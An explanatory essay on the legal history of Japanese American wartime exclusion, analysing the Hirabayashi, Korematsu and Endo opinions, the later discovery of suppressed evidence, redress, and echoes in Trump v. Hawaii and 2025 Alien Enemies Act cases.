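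Lieutenant General John L. DeWitt, the commander responsible for defending the West Coast, could issue orders but had no criminal penalty to enforce them, so the War Department asked Congress for one. The secretary of war told Congress that DeWitt did not want to proceed until "enforcement machinery" existed. Congress passed the bill within two weeks. Like Roosevelt's order, the bill named no group, but its supporters explained that the army meant to control citizens of Japanese descent as well as aliens.

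| Date in 1942 | Measure | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| February 19 | Executive Order 9066 | Lets commanders exclude anyone from military areas |
| March 2 | Public Proclamation No. 1 | Makes the coast a military area |
| March 18 | Executive Order 9102 | Creates the War Relocation Authority, a civilian agency |
| March 21 | Act of Congress | Punishes violation of a commander's restrictions with up to a year in prison and a $5,000 fine |
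| March 24 | Public Proclamation No. 3 | Imposes a curfew from 8 p.m. to 6 a.m. |
| March 27 | Public Proclamation No. 4 | Forbids people of Japanese ancestry to leave the coastal area until further orders |
| May 3 | Civilian Exclusion Order No. 34 | Bars them from the district that included Korematsu's home after May 9, except inside an army assembly centre |
| May 19 | Civilian Restrictive Order No. 1 | Forbids them to leave the centres without permission |

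The curfew covered German, Italian and Japanese nationals, but the only American citizens it covered were those of Japanese ancestry. DeWitt at first encouraged people to move inland on their own, and 4,889 did. In late March he stopped this and began to clear the coast district by district, eventually issuing 108 exclusion orders. Someone from each household had to report for instructions. The army then took the family to an "assembly center", a temporary guarded camp, and later to one of ten fenced "relocation centers" in remote parts of six western states and Arkansas.

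Counts of those confined differ because they cover different camps. The army transferred 108,503 people to the relocation centres, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Ex parte Mitsuye Endo* (1944). The National Archives says about 122,000 people were moved to assembly centres, nearly 70,000 of them citizens. The Irei Project, which is compiling the names of everyone held in any of the wartime camps, lists more than 126,000. By November 2024, its researchers had identified nearly 6,000 people whom earlier records had omitted, including a baby who lived only a few hours in the Pomona assembly centre, USC Dornsife reports. The government charged none of the citizens it removed with disloyalty.

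### *Hirabayashi* and the curfew

Gordon Hirabayashi, a senior at the University of Washington, was born in Seattle and had never been to Japan. In May 1942 he stayed out after curfew and refused to register for removal, because he believed complying would waive his rights as a citizen. A jury convicted him on both counts. The judge sentenced him to three months for each, to be served at the same time.

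This arrangement let the U.S. Supreme Court avoid the larger issue, because if the curfew conviction stood, Hirabayashi would serve the same three months however it ruled on the order to register. In *Hirabayashi v. United States* (1943), Chief Justice Stone therefore reviewed only the curfew and wrote several times that he was deciding nothing else. The justices unanimously upheld the curfew.

Stone conceded that distinctions between citizens based on ancestry are "by their very nature odious to a free people". But he thought the danger of sabotage and invasion allowed the government to consider ancestry when it bore on loyalty. He first asked whether Congress and DeWitt had "any substantial basis" for thinking the curfew necessary. Later in the opinion, he required only "a rational basis" and said that whether the justices would have made the same decision "is irrelevant".

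Stone cited Japan's naval superiority in the Pacific and the California factories that held about a quarter, by value, of the country's major aircraft contracts. He also wrote that the people under curfew had not assimilated and had little social contact with white neighbours. He noted that many of their children attended Japanese-language schools, some of which were "generally believed" to spread nationalist propaganda, and that about 10,000 had received some of their education in Japan. He added that Japanese law treated many American-born children as citizens of Japan. Stone concluded that Congress and the army could reasonably infer a continuing attachment to Japan.

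He cited congressional reports, the census and academic studies for these claims, but no trial testimony. None of these sources showed that a particular person, or any given share of the group, was disloyal.

One part of the reasoning was circular. Stone acknowledged in a footnote that federal law barred Japanese immigrants from citizenship and, since 1924, from entering the country. State laws kept them from owning land, and employers often refused them skilled work. Stone wrote that these restrictions "may well have tended to increase their isolation" and, in many cases, their attachment to Japan. People who are treated badly may plausibly become less loyal, but if a court accepts this as a reason for suspicion without evidence about what anyone has done, a government's past discrimination becomes a justification for more of it.

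In footnote four of *Carolene Products*, Stone suggested that courts look harder at laws aimed at "discrete and insular minorities". Five years later, in *Hirabayashi*, he reviewed such a measure, but he treated Japanese Americans' insularity as a reason to suspect them and applied a lenient test.

Three justices wrote concurring opinions. Douglas argued that the number of disloyal people made no difference to the army's power, because finding them would take as long whether they were 9% of the group or 99%. He also thought Hirabayashi should have obeyed first and sought a hearing afterwards, just as a conscientious objector had to accept induction before he could challenge his draft classification in court. Frank Murphy voted to uphold the curfew with evident reluctance. He wrote that it bore "a melancholy resemblance" to the treatment of Jews in Germany and went to "the very brink of constitutional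 power". Wiley Rutledge agreed with Stone but rejected any suggestion that courts could not review what an officer did once an emergency existed.

### Black's opinion in *Korematsu*

Prosecutors charged Fred Korematsu with being in San Leandro on May 30, 1942, three weeks after the exclusion order took effect there. A federal court convicted him, suspended his sentence and gave him five years' probation. The army took him into custody at once and sent him to an assembly centre. On December 18, 1944, the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the conviction 6–3.

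Justice Hugo Black began his majority opinion in Korematsu by calling legal restrictions on a single racial group "immediately suspect". He wrote that courts must subject them to "the most rigid scrutiny", and that "pressing public necessity" might sometimes justify them but racial antagonism never could.

Black then relied on *Hirabayashi*. DeWitt had issued both the curfew and the exclusion order under the same statute and executive order, to prevent espionage and sabotage. Black admitted that losing one's home was a far greater deprivation than having to stay in it at night. He wrote that only "apprehension by the proper military authorities of the gravest imminent danger" could justify either measure. Despite its strict wording, this test depended on what the army feared, and a government can prove that its generals were afraid much more easily than it can prove that they had good reason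 to be.

In *Korematsu*, Black quoted *Hirabayashi*. The justices could not "reject as unfounded" the judgment that the group included disloyal people whom the army could not quickly identify. They also could not say that the government had no ground for thinking these people a menace. Holmes had used a similar double negative in *Buck*. Black had "no doubt" that most of the group were loyal.

Black also rejected Korematsu's claim that the danger of invasion had passed by May 1942. The claim was open to dispute, since Japan kept its naval advantage until the Battle of Midway in June. But Black wrote only that he had given it "careful consideration" and did not discuss the military position in May.

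Black next separated exclusion from detention. He read DeWitt's orders as imposing distinct duties to leave the area, to report to an assembly centre, and to go under military control to a relocation centre. Korematsu was convicted of breaking only the first. Black noted that the army had released some people from assembly centres on condition that they stayed out of the prohibited zone, so Korematsu might never have reached a relocation centre. Black wrote that it would be "time enough" to rule on detention when the government applied a detention order to him. Courts normally decide only the issue before them, which keeps judges from settling hard questions on a thin record. But Korematsu was already in custody when he appealed, and no one could comply with the exclusion order without entering the camp system.

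Black also answered colleagues who thought exclusion and detention were inseparable. He wrote that the power to exclude people includes the power to do it by force, and that any use of force involves some detention, so he would uphold the order on either view. He objected to the term "concentration camps" and said the case concerned "nothing but an exclusion order".

He also denied that racial hostility had anything to do with Korematsu's exclusion. He said the army had excluded Korematsu because the country was at war with Japan, because the military authorities feared an invasion, and because Congress had placed its confidence in them, "as inevitably it must". But Congress had only made it a crime to violate military orders, including orders DeWitt had not yet issued. It had never voted on a finding that exclusion was necessary.

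Finally, Black refused to use "the calm perspective of hindsight" to call the army's actions unjustified. The principle is fair to officials who must act quickly on poor information, but he applied it unevenly. He had already defended the army by citing later findings that about 5,000 American citizens of Japanese ancestry had refused to swear unqualified allegiance to the United States and that several thousand people had asked to go to Japan. Investigators learned this after the army had forced these people from their homes, so it is weak evidence of what they would have done in the spring of 1942.

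Black announced a strict test but applied the lenient one from *Hirabayashi*. The strict test required him to ask why the army needed to exclude citizens it had no reason to suspect, and why the curfew was inadequate. He reported only that the military authorities had "concluded" that the curfew was inadequate. He had said that racial antagonism was the one motive that could never justify such an order, but he answered the charge of racial antagonism by accepting the army's judgment that exclusion was a "military imperative", and so relied partly on DeWitt's own assessment to clear DeWitt of prejudice.

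### Frankfurter on the war power

Felix Frankfurter joined Black's opinion but read the orders differently. He thought Korematsu had a duty to leave the area "only by the method prescribed", which meant reporting to an assembly centre. Black had made the case seem narrower by separating exclusion from detention, but Frankfurter upheld the conviction without that separation.

Frankfurter argued that the power to wage war is as much a part of the Constitution as its protections for individuals. In his view, the Constitution authorizes an order that is a reasonable means of fighting a war, even if the same order would be unlawful in peacetime. He compared such an order to a regulator's order that stays within the power to regulate commerce. He accepted that the war power has constitutional limits, but he treated DeWitt's order as within them if it was reasonable, and he did not examine DeWitt's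 reasons for it.

### Roberts on the trap

Owen Roberts thought the majority had decided a hypothetical case. He might have accepted an order that temporarily excluded people from a dangerous area and let them go anywhere else, as firefighters keep people away from a burning street. Even then, he wrote, a court must be free to ask whether an emergency existed and whether it had continued, whatever the commander said.

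Korematsu, by contrast, faced two conflicting orders. Proclamation No. 4 forbade him to leave the coastal area, and Exclusion Order No. 34 then forbade him to be in his part of it unless he was inside an assembly centre. Roberts called such a centre "a euphemism for a prison", since nobody could leave without military permission. He described the orders as "a cleverly devised trap" whose real purpose was to lock Korematsu up. In his view, the government had convicted a citizen for refusing to go to a concentration camp, and had ordered him there because of his ancestry without inquiring into his loyalty.

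Black replied that the March proclamation applied only until a later order directed otherwise, as the May order did. He was right that the orders did not literally require Korematsu both to stay and to go, but this does not answer Roberts's main point, because the only lawful way to leave the area was through a guarded camp. By May 30, the date of Korematsu's alleged offense, DeWitt had also forbidden people to leave the camps.

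Roberts also rejected the idea that Korematsu should have gone to the centre and then asked a court to free him, because that would require a citizen to obey an unconstitutional command, lose his liberty, and challenge the command from prison. Douglas had defended much the same sequence in *Hirabayashi*. How reasonable that sequence is depends on how fast the courts work, and they took more than two years to free Mitsuye Endo.

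### Murphy on the army's evidence

Murphy, who had voted for the curfew, now wrote that exclusion went over the brink and into "the ugly abyss of racism". He agreed that the army should have wide discretion, because commanders know things judges do not, and he accepted that fear of invasion in early 1942 was real. In his view, the exclusion needed only "some reasonable relation" to removing the danger.

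This test sounds easier to pass than Black's rigid scrutiny, but Murphy examined the army's reasons and found that they did not meet it.

His main source was DeWitt's *Final Report* on the removal, which the army made public in January 1944. In it, DeWitt wrote that Japanese Americans belonged to an "enemy race" whose "racial strains are undiluted", and counted 112,000 "potential enemies" on the coast. He noted that no sabotage had occurred by February 1942 and called this "a disturbing and confirming indication" that it would occur. On that reasoning, both sabotage and its absence would have been evidence of disloyalty. DeWitt had also told a congressional committee in April 1943 that there was no way to determine the loyalty of people of Japanese ancestry, and that an American citizen of Japanese descent was "still a Japanese".

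Murphy then went through the report's particular claims:

- DeWitt suggested that Japanese Americans had settled near strategic sites so that they could commit sabotage. Murphy answered that economic and social conditions had fixed where they lived many years earlier.
- The report cited dual citizenship. Murphy explained that Japan had simply claimed the children of its nationals wherever they were born, and that it had since largely given up the practice.
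- DeWitt hinted that Japanese Americans were responsible for three minor attacks on the coast. One of these took place in September 1942, when the army had already moved them into camps.
- The report gave lack of time as the reason for not holding individual hearings. Nearly four months had passed between Pearl Harbor and the first exclusion order, and the army took almost eleven months to finish the removals.

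Most of these claims were about culture and society, subjects on which a general has no special knowledge. Murphy therefore gave them less weight than a military judgment, such as where the enemy fleet might strike. Stone had relied on some of the same claims in *Hirabayashi*. He and Murphy cited two of the same books on Japanese Americans, but Murphy took them as evidence that the group would readily integrate if white Americans allowed it.

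Murphy also explained who had wanted the removal. The secretary of a California growers' association had openly admitted that its members wanted to get rid of their Japanese competitors "for selfish reasons". This helps explain where many of the accusations came from, though it does not prove that DeWitt shared the motive.

As an alternative, Murphy pointed to Britain's individual hearings, in which 112 boards had examined about 74,000 German and Austrian aliens in six months. The boards freed about 64,000 from all special restrictions and interned 2,000. At that pace, hearings for all 112,000 people of Japanese ancestry on the West Coast would have taken about nine months, and hearings for the 70,000 citizens among them less than six. The army could have kept the curfew in force meanwhile. But when Britain feared invasion in the summer of 1940, it interned thousands of the people its boards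 had cleared. Murphy's comparison shows that individual hearings were practical, but not that a government that feared invasion would abide by the results.

### Jackson's refusal to ratify

In his dissent, Justice Robert Jackson wrote that Korematsu's crime consisted of being in the state where he was a citizen and had always lived. An enemy alien from Germany or a convicted traitor on parole could have stood beside him in San Leandro without breaking DeWitt's order. Jackson argued that the order made Korematsu a criminal because he belonged to "a race from which there is no way to resign". Jackson also wrote that "guilt is personal and not inheritable", and that the Constitution forbids punishing even a traitor's descendants for his treason.

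But Jackson said he could not tell from the evidence whether DeWitt's orders were reasonable military precautions. No court had taken evidence on the question, so the justices had only DeWitt's "unsworn, self-serving statement", untested by cross-examination. Jackson knew that people disputed the credibility of DeWitt's report, but not that the government had withheld evidence against it. He thought courts would always lack the evidence to judge military orders, because armies act on secret information and unprovable assumptions. He therefore called judicial review of military necessity "wholly delusive".

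Black and Frankfurter thought judges had to enforce the order if they could not fault it. Jackson treated whether judges could fault an order and whether they had to enforce it as separate questions. He accepted that a commander might have to act outside the Constitution, and he did not want the courts to interfere. But he argued that a civil court can apply only law, and that it becomes one of the "instruments of military policy" if it convicts people for disobeying such an order.

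Jackson also thought the judges' approval of the order could do more lasting harm than the order itself. A military order usually ends with the emergency, and the next commander can revoke it. A Supreme Court ruling that the order is constitutional establishes a principle that "lies about like a loaded weapon" for any later official with a plausible claim of urgency. His example was *Hirabayashi*, which Stone had carefully limited to the curfew and which Black used eighteen months later to uphold exclusion.

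Frankfurter thought Jackson's position was untenable. He argued that an order is constitutional if it is a reasonable exercise of the war power, and that calling it both reasonable and unconstitutional is mere "dialectic". Jackson's best answer is that the constitution contains some limits that necessity cannot lift, including one that forbids convicting people for their ancestry. On this reading Jackson is consistent, because he could vote to reverse the conviction without assessing the army's reasons. But his earlier vote to uphold Hirabayashi's conviction is harder to explain, since that conviction had also depended on ancestry. He came close to admitting this, writing that the justices had "yielded" in that case and should learn from it.

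Jackson's position is much harder to maintain once someone in a camp asks to be released. Reversing Korematsu's conviction would have ended his probation, but the army had not relied on his sentence to detain him. If he had sought habeas corpus, an order requiring a jailer to justify a detention, a judge would have had to either interfere with the army by freeing him or accept that the Constitution protected him from a criminal record but not from indefinite confinement. Jackson gave no rule for that choice. He wrote that the main restraints on those who command military force must be the political judgment of their contemporaries and the moral judgment of history, which offered little protection to a minority with few votes.

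Refusing to convict could still have had practical effects. DeWitt had not wanted to begin the removals until he could enforce them with criminal penalties. If judges had refused to impose those penalties in the spring of 1942, he would have had to rely on troops and voluntary compliance. By December 1944 the removals were long over, and a refusal could mainly have denied the government a precedent.

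Jackson was also too pessimistic about what judges can assess. DeWitt had published his reasons, and Murphy showed in the same case that a judge could read them and notice that many concerned race and culture. Jackson was right that judges could not have known the army's secrets, but courts can still check some claims of military necessity.

### *Ex parte Endo*

On the day it decided *Korematsu*, the Court unanimously ordered the release of Mitsuye Endo, a citizen whom the army had removed from Sacramento. She had applied for habeas corpus in July 1942. A federal judge denied her petition a year later, and the authorities moved her from a camp in California to one in Utah while her appeal was pending.

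The government conceded that Endo was loyal and law-abiding. In August 1943 the War Relocation Authority gave her "leave clearance", but she still could not leave without applying for "indefinite leave" and meeting one of fourteen conditions, such as having an approved job. Even then, the Authority would refuse if it found that "community sentiment is unfavorable" in the place where she meant to live. Endo never applied for indefinite leave, because she was challenging the Authority's power to require it.

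Government lawyers defended the system as a way to prevent a disorderly migration into hostile towns, but admitted that holding Endo had no direct connection with preventing espionage or sabotage. DeWitt's own report also traced the long detention to other people's hostility. He had written that military necessity required only moving people away from the coast and dispersing them, and that federal supervision followed because "the interior states would not accept an uncontrolled Japanese migration".

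Writing for the U.S. Supreme Court, Douglas considered whether anyone had authorized Mitsuye Endo's detention and did not decide whether the Constitution allowed it. He reasoned that judges should assume the makers of a wartime measure intended to restrict liberty no more than they clearly stated. Neither Roosevelt's orders nor the Act of March 21 mentioned detention, and their only purpose was to prevent espionage and sabotage. Some power to detain might be implied for that purpose, but a loyal citizen is "by definition not a spy or a saboteur". The War Relocation Authority therefore had no power to hold Endo once it conceded her loyalty.

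Courts often prefer to interpret a statute narrowly rather than rule on a constitutional question. This approach let the justices free Endo without accusing Congress or the president of violating the Constitution. It also left open whether Congress could explicitly authorize the same detention.

Roberts agreed that Endo should go free but thought the Court's reasoning evaded the issue. He pointed out that the executive had published its detention rules in official regulations and a handbook, and that Congress had funded the camps after hearing how they worked. To blame subordinates for exceeding their authority, he wrote, was "to hide one's head in the sand". Douglas answered that Congress had voted a lump sum for the Authority's whole programme, which did not show that it approved every part. Roberts would have held that detaining an admittedly loyal citizen for years violated due process.

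The two rulings of December 18 are formally compatible. *Korematsu* concerned an exclusion order in May 1942, when the army said it could not yet tell who was loyal, while *Endo* concerned the detention of someone officials had already found loyal. Yet no one had questioned Korematsu's loyalty either. The Court upheld his conviction for staying out of the same detention system that it ruled had no authority to keep Endo. About 80,000 people were still in the relocation centres at the end of July 1944.

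Murphy pointed out that the exclusion orders still barred Endo from Sacramento, where she wanted to return. The army had announced on December 17, the day before the rulings, that it would end the mass exclusion in January.

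## How Korematsu was discredited, and how courts defer now

When the Supreme Court upheld Fred Korematsu's conviction in December 1944, lawyers at the Justice Department already knew that some of the army's most serious accusations against Japanese Americans were false. Two of them had tried to warn the justices in a footnote, but their superiors weakened it. The documents that prove this lay in government files until the early 1980s.

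### What the government knew

Lieutenant Commander Kenneth Ringle, a naval intelligence officer who spoke Japanese, had been studying the Japanese communities of southern California since 1940. He sent his superiors a report in January 1942, about three weeks before Roosevelt signed Executive Order 9066. Ringle estimated that about 3,500 people of Japanese descent nationwide, fewer than 3% of the total, might act as saboteurs or enemy agents. He wrote that the authorities had already arrested or identified the most dangerous of them, and recommended judging people as individuals and "not on a racial basis".

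Ringle's estimate of several thousand potential agents was consistent with some of what the government told the Court. That many would be a serious threat, and Justice Douglas argued in *Hirabayashi* that the number made no difference if the army could not find them quickly. But Ringle also claimed that officials could find them and had already found most of them, which damaged the government's case.

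Edward Ennis, who ran the Justice Department's unit for enemy aliens, learned of Ringle's views while the department was preparing for *Hirabayashi*. On April 30, 1943, ten days before the argument, he told Solicitor General Charles Fahy, who represented the government in the Supreme Court, that leaving the report out "might approximate the suppression of evidence". Fahy left it out and argued that the army could not have separated the loyal from the disloyal in time.

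The first version of DeWitt's own *Final Report*, printed in April 1943, undercut that argument too. In it DeWitt denied that the army had lacked time for individual inquiries, and wrote that no inquiry, however long, could have separated "the sheep from the goats". This was a claim about Japanese ancestry rather than about an emergency, and it would have embarrassed lawyers who were about to plead urgency. John McCloy, the assistant secretary of war, wanted it changed. DeWitt at first refused, then gave way, and the new text said only that "no ready means existed" for telling who was loyal. On June 29, eight days after the Court ruled in *Hirabayashi*, a warrant officer certified that he had watched the army burn the drafts and proofs of the original. The War Department never showed that version to the Justice Department. When Justice Murphy attacked the excuse of lack of time in his *Korematsu*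 dissent, he did not know that DeWitt had originally disclaimed it.

In the version published in January 1944, DeWitt still alleged illicit radio transmissions and light signals from the shore to enemy submarines. Attorney General Francis Biddle asked the FBI and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which monitored the airwaves, whether this was true. J. Edgar Hoover replied in February that the FBI had no information of any such signalling. The FCC's chairman, James Fly, replied in April that his staff had investigated 760 reports of suspicious signals on the West Coast in the months after Pearl Harbor. Of these, 641 involved no radio signal, and none of the rest turned out to be illicit. The FCC had also told DeWitt early in 1942 that his own radio operators were too poorly trained to identify what they heard.

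Ennis and his colleague John Burling therefore wanted the government to disown this part of the report in its *Korematsu* brief. Burling drafted a footnote saying that DeWitt's account of the signalling conflicted with information the Justice Department had, and that the government did not ask the Court to accept it. He told his superiors it was unfair to leave "these lies" uncorrected in an official publication. The War Department objected while the brief was at the printer. After negotiations, the footnote said only that the government relied on the *Final Report* for the facts recited in the brief.

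A careful reader could tell that the government's lawyers were distancing themselves from DeWitt, but not why. One of the lawyers on Korematsu's side noticed and suggested at oral argument that the government had abandoned its claim of military necessity. Fahy denied it and assured the justices that "no person in any responsible position has ever taken a contrary position". But Biddle and Ennis had both opposed the removal in 1942.

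Charles Sheehan, a government lawyer, defended Fahy in a 2014 article, arguing that he had acted honourably and that Ringle's report was not the navy's official view. That would have been a good reason to give the Court the report with a caveat rather than withhold it. Sheehan's defence is weaker on the signalling claims, because the FBI and the FCC had stated their views officially.

### How Herzig-Yoshinaga and Irons found the record

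Aiko Herzig-Yoshinaga was seventeen when the army sent her to the Manzanar camp in California. She had no training as a historian, but in the late 1970s she began spending her days reading and indexing the wartime files at the National Archives. In 1981 a new federal commission hired her as a researcher. The following year she noticed a bound copy of the *Final Report* on an archivist's desk. It had handwritten changes in the margins, and she recognized it as a surviving copy of the version the army had tried to destroy.

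Peter Irons, a lawyer and political scientist, was meanwhile writing a book about the lawyers in the wartime cases, later published as *Justice at War* (1983). In 1981 he obtained the Justice Department's case files and found the memos in which Ennis and Burling protested. He and Herzig-Yoshinaga pooled what they had found. Early in 1982 Irons showed some of the documents to Korematsu, who had rarely spoken about his case, even to his children. Korematsu agreed to go back to court.

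### The commission's finding

Congress created the Commission on Wartime Relocation and Internment of Civilians in 1980. It heard more than 750 witnesses, and its report, *Personal Justice Denied*, came out in February 1983. The commission found that military necessity had not justified Executive Order 9066. It attributed the removal and incarceration to "race prejudice, war hysteria and a failure of political leadership", and wrote that *Korematsu* lay "overruled in the court of history".

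McCloy, then in his eighties, still defended the removal. So did David Lowman, a former National Security Agency official, who pointed to decoded Japanese diplomatic cables from 1941, known as MAGIC. In some of them, Tokyo instructed its consulates to recruit informants, including people of Japanese descent born in America. The commission answered in an addendum that the cables did not show that Japan had built a network among Japanese Americans, and that they could not explain the removal of a whole population. The cables are evidence that Japan wanted spies, which nobody disputed, but they do not support the claims DeWitt made.

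### The coram nobis rulings

A writ of coram nobis lets a court reopen a criminal conviction to correct a fundamental error of fact, even after the defendant has served the sentence. In January 1983 volunteer lawyers, many of them children of people who had been in the camps, filed petitions for Korematsu, Gordon Hirabayashi and Minoru Yasui, an Oregon lawyer convicted of breaking the curfew.

The government neither defended Korematsu's conviction nor admitted misconduct. It offered to have the conviction set aside if the court dismissed his petition, which meant the court would not have ruled on the evidence. Judge Marilyn Hall Patel refused. She vacated the conviction in November 1983 and explained why in an April 1984 opinion. She found substantial support in the record for the charge that the government had deliberately omitted relevant information and given the courts misleading information.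 She also wrote that nobody could now say how the Supreme Court would have ruled if it had known. In Yasui's case, an Oregon judge accepted the kind of bargain Patel had rejected and vacated the conviction without making findings. Yasui appealed but died in 1986.

Only Hirabayashi's case got a full hearing on the evidence, and Lowman testified there for the government. In 1986 Judge Donald Voorhees vacated the conviction for refusing to register for removal, because the War Department had hidden DeWitt's original report. But he let the curfew conviction stand because he considered a curfew a much smaller burden. In September 1987 a federal appeals court ordered him to vacate both. Judge Mary Schroeder pointed out that the wartime government had defended the curfew and the exclusion with the same argument about lack of time, so the concealment had tainted both.

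These rulings removed three men's criminal records and put the government's conduct into a judicial record, but they could do little more. Coram nobis corrects errors of fact, and Patel said she had no power to correct errors of law. A trial judge cannot overrule the Supreme Court, so the reasoning in *Korematsu*, which Jackson had compared to a loaded weapon, remained available to any later court that wanted to use it. The writ also could not help most of the people the army had confined, because it requires a conviction and the government had charged almost none of them.

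A separate class action sought billions of dollars in damages for everyone incarcerated. The courts dismissed it because the plaintiffs had sued too late, and the case ended in 1988.

### Redress and the 2011 admission

Congress paid about $37 million to settle claims for lost property under a 1948 act. It first paid for lost liberty under the Civil Liberties Act, which President Ronald Reagan signed on August 10, 1988. In that act, Congress apologized, blamed the incarceration on racial prejudice, wartime hysteria and failed political leadership, and granted $20,000 to each eligible person alive on that date. Payments began in October 1990, oldest recipients first. They totaled about $1.6 billion and went to 82,219 people, equal to about two-thirds of the number confined. That is a far larger share than any state's sterilization payments reached.

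The act left out about 2,200 people of Japanese descent whom the United States had brought from Latin America, mostly Peru, and interned. They had been neither citizens nor legal residents. Under a 1998 settlement, those who qualified could claim $5,000.

The Justice Department did not publicly acknowledge Fahy's conduct until May 2011. Neal Katyal, then acting solicitor general, wrote that Fahy had known of the Ringle report and kept it from the Court, and had not disclosed that the FBI and FCC had discredited the signalling claims. He noted that the justices give the solicitor general's statements "special credence". The admission had no legal effect, but it showed a weakness in deference to the executive, since a court that accepts what government lawyers say about secret information can be misled by what they leave out.

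### *Trump v. Hawaii*

In December 2015 Donald Trump, then a candidate for president, called for "a total and complete shutdown of Muslims entering the United States". As president he issued three travel bans. The third, in September 2017, restricted entry from Chad, Iran, Libya, North Korea, Somalia, Syria, Venezuela and Yemen. Katyal represented Hawaii in challenging it, but the Supreme Court upheld the ban in June 2018 by five votes to four.

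Chief Justice John Roberts first held that the immigration statute gave the president very broad power to suspend entry. He then considered the claim that the ban violated the First Amendment by targeting a religion. In cases about admitting foreigners, the Court had traditionally asked only whether the government gave a legitimate reason on the face of its decision. Roberts assumed that he could also look at Trump's statements, but he applied only rational basis review, which meant the ban would stand if it could reasonably be understood to rest on something other than hostility to Muslims.

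He found several reasons to think one could. The text did not mention religion. Officials had reviewed how well every country shared information about travellers. The Muslim-majority countries on the list had about 8% of the world's Muslims, and Congress or earlier administrations had already singled out those countries as security risks. The government had also dropped three Muslim-majority countries over successive versions of the list.

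Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Ruth Bader Ginsburg, thought a reasonable observer would conclude that anti-Muslim feeling was the main reason for the travel ban. She compared the case with *Korematsu*, writing that in both the government had invoked a vague threat to justify a sweeping exclusion and had kept its own agencies' assessment from the public. The report on which the ban supposedly rested was secret and only 17 pages long. As Balls & Strikes recounts, she accused the majority of accepting a "misguided invitation" to approve a discriminatory policy and of replacing one "gravely wrong" decision with another.

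Sotomayor was quoting Roberts. He had answered her dissent by writing that *Korematsu* was "gravely wrong the day it was decided" and, quoting Jackson's dissent in that case, that it "has no place in law under the Constitution". But he denied that it had anything to do with the travel ban. *Korematsu* concerned the forced relocation of American citizens explicitly because of their race, he wrote, while the ban was neutral on its face and denied foreigners a privilege of admission.

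The two policies did treat people very differently. The travel ban put no one in a camp, and a foreigner abroad has a much weaker claim to enter the country than a citizen has to stay at home. The point about neutral wording is less convincing, because Executive Order 9066 named no ethnic group either, and everyone involved knew it was aimed at people of Japanese ancestry.

Roberts also condemned the result in *Korematsu* without saying how the justices should have reached a different one. He did not say that they had deferred too much to DeWitt or extend the repudiation to *Hirabayashi*, the source of the lenient test. Since the travel ban case did not depend on *Korematsu*, some lawyers regard the repudiation as a nonbinding remark. That matters little in practice, because no government lawyer is likely to cite *Korematsu* again, but *Hirabayashi*'s reasoning is more likely to survive.

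In an essay on the case, Katyal wrote that the majority had hidden the ban's history from its readers, much as the *Korematsu* majority had, and left the dissent to supply it. This is a little unfair to Roberts, who did quote the 2015 statement. A stronger complaint is that he then applied a test under which the statement could hardly matter. Roberts did at least announce the test he used, whereas Black in 1944 announced a strict test and applied a lenient one.

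### The Alien Enemies Act in 2025

The Alien Enemies Act of 1798 lets the president detain and remove citizens of a hostile country. It applies when Congress has declared war, or when the president proclaims that a foreign nation or government has carried out, attempted or threatened an "invasion or predatory incursion". Before 2025, presidents had used it only in the War of 1812 and the two world wars. Roosevelt used it against Japanese, German and Italian nationals. The mass removal of American citizens from the West Coast rested on Executive Order 9066, but many Japanese American families experienced both. Officials held Larry Oda's father under the act for more than three years, and Oda was born in an internment camp in Texas, according to the Asian Law Caucus' *Civil Rights Groups Call for Accountability over Trump Overreach* (2026).

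On March 14, 2025, Trump invoked the act against Venezuelan members of Tren de Aragua, a gang that began in a Venezuelan prison. He declared that the gang was invading the United States, partly at the direction of Venezuela's government. The next day officials flew accused members out of the country, and the planes kept going after a federal judge ordered a halt. CBS News reports that the administration deported hundreds of accused members under the act and sent some to a maximum-security prison in El Salvador. Many of those sent to the prison later went to Venezuela in a prisoner exchange.

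| Date | Court | Notice and hearings | The president's finding of an invasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 7, 2025 | Supreme Court, *Trump v. J.G.G.* | Detainees must get notice and time to seek habeas corpus | Not decided |
| May 16, 2025 | Supreme Court, *A.A.R.P. v. Trump* | About 24 hours' notice is too little | Sent to the Fifth Circuit |
| September 2, 2025 | Fifth Circuit, three judges, *W.M.M. v. Trump* | Seven days is enough on the current evidence | Facts accepted, but they do not amount to an invasion |
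| August 13, 2026 | Fifth Circuit, full court, *W.M.M. v. Trump* | Not decided | Not decided |

In *J.G.G.* the Supreme Court gave the administration a partial victory, holding by five votes to four that detainees must challenge removal through habeas corpus in the district where the government holds them. One judge could therefore no longer stop removals for the whole country. But all the justices agreed that detainees were entitled to judicial review. Sotomayor stressed in her dissent, quoted by Reason, that the government now conceded detainees must also have adequate notice.

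This is a real change from the wartime cases. In *Hirabayashi*, Douglas had told citizens to obey first and seek a hearing afterwards. In 2025 the Court required that foreigners whom the president had called enemies get a chance to be heard before removal. It enforced the rule twelve days later, just before one in the morning on April 19, by barring the government from removing a group of detainees in northern Texas who were about to leave the country. In its May opinion, the Court justified requiring the hearing first by noting that the government had said elsewhere that it could not bring back someone it had sent to the Salvadoran prison by mistake.

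Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson cited *Korematsu* in her *J.G.G.* dissent to make a point about procedure rather than deference. She objected that the majority had decided a grave question in an emergency order, without full briefing or argument. She wrote that when the Court had gone wrong in the past, as in *Korematsu*, it at least "left a record so posterity could see how it went wrong".

### Facts, labels and the president's word

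Neither Supreme Court ruling settled how far judges must accept a president's word that an invasion is under way. The main precedent is *Ludecke v. Watkins* (1948). The government had arrested Kurt Ludecke, a German, the day after Pearl Harbor, and still wanted to deport him three years after Germany surrendered. He argued that the war was over. The Court refused, by five votes to four, to question President Truman's view that a state of war continued. Felix Frankfurter, who had defended the war power in *Korematsu*, wrote that such matters were political judgments for which judges have "neither technical competence nor official responsibility". But he left judges free to decide "questions of interpretation and constitutionality", and to check whether a particular person was an alien enemy. Black, who wrote the Court's opinion in *Korematsu*, dissented.

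Southwick (2025) based the Fifth Circuit panel's decision in *W.M.M. v. Trump* on that exception. He accepted the president's account of what had happened, including the disputed claim that Venezuela's government was directing the gang. But he decided for himself whether those events counted as an "invasion", because that was a question about the meaning of a statute. He concluded from dictionaries, letters and speeches of the period that an invasion meant hostile entry by a military force under another country's direction, and that a "predatory incursion" was a smaller attack by an organized armed force. Illegal migration and drug trafficking were neither, even if a foreign government encouraged them.

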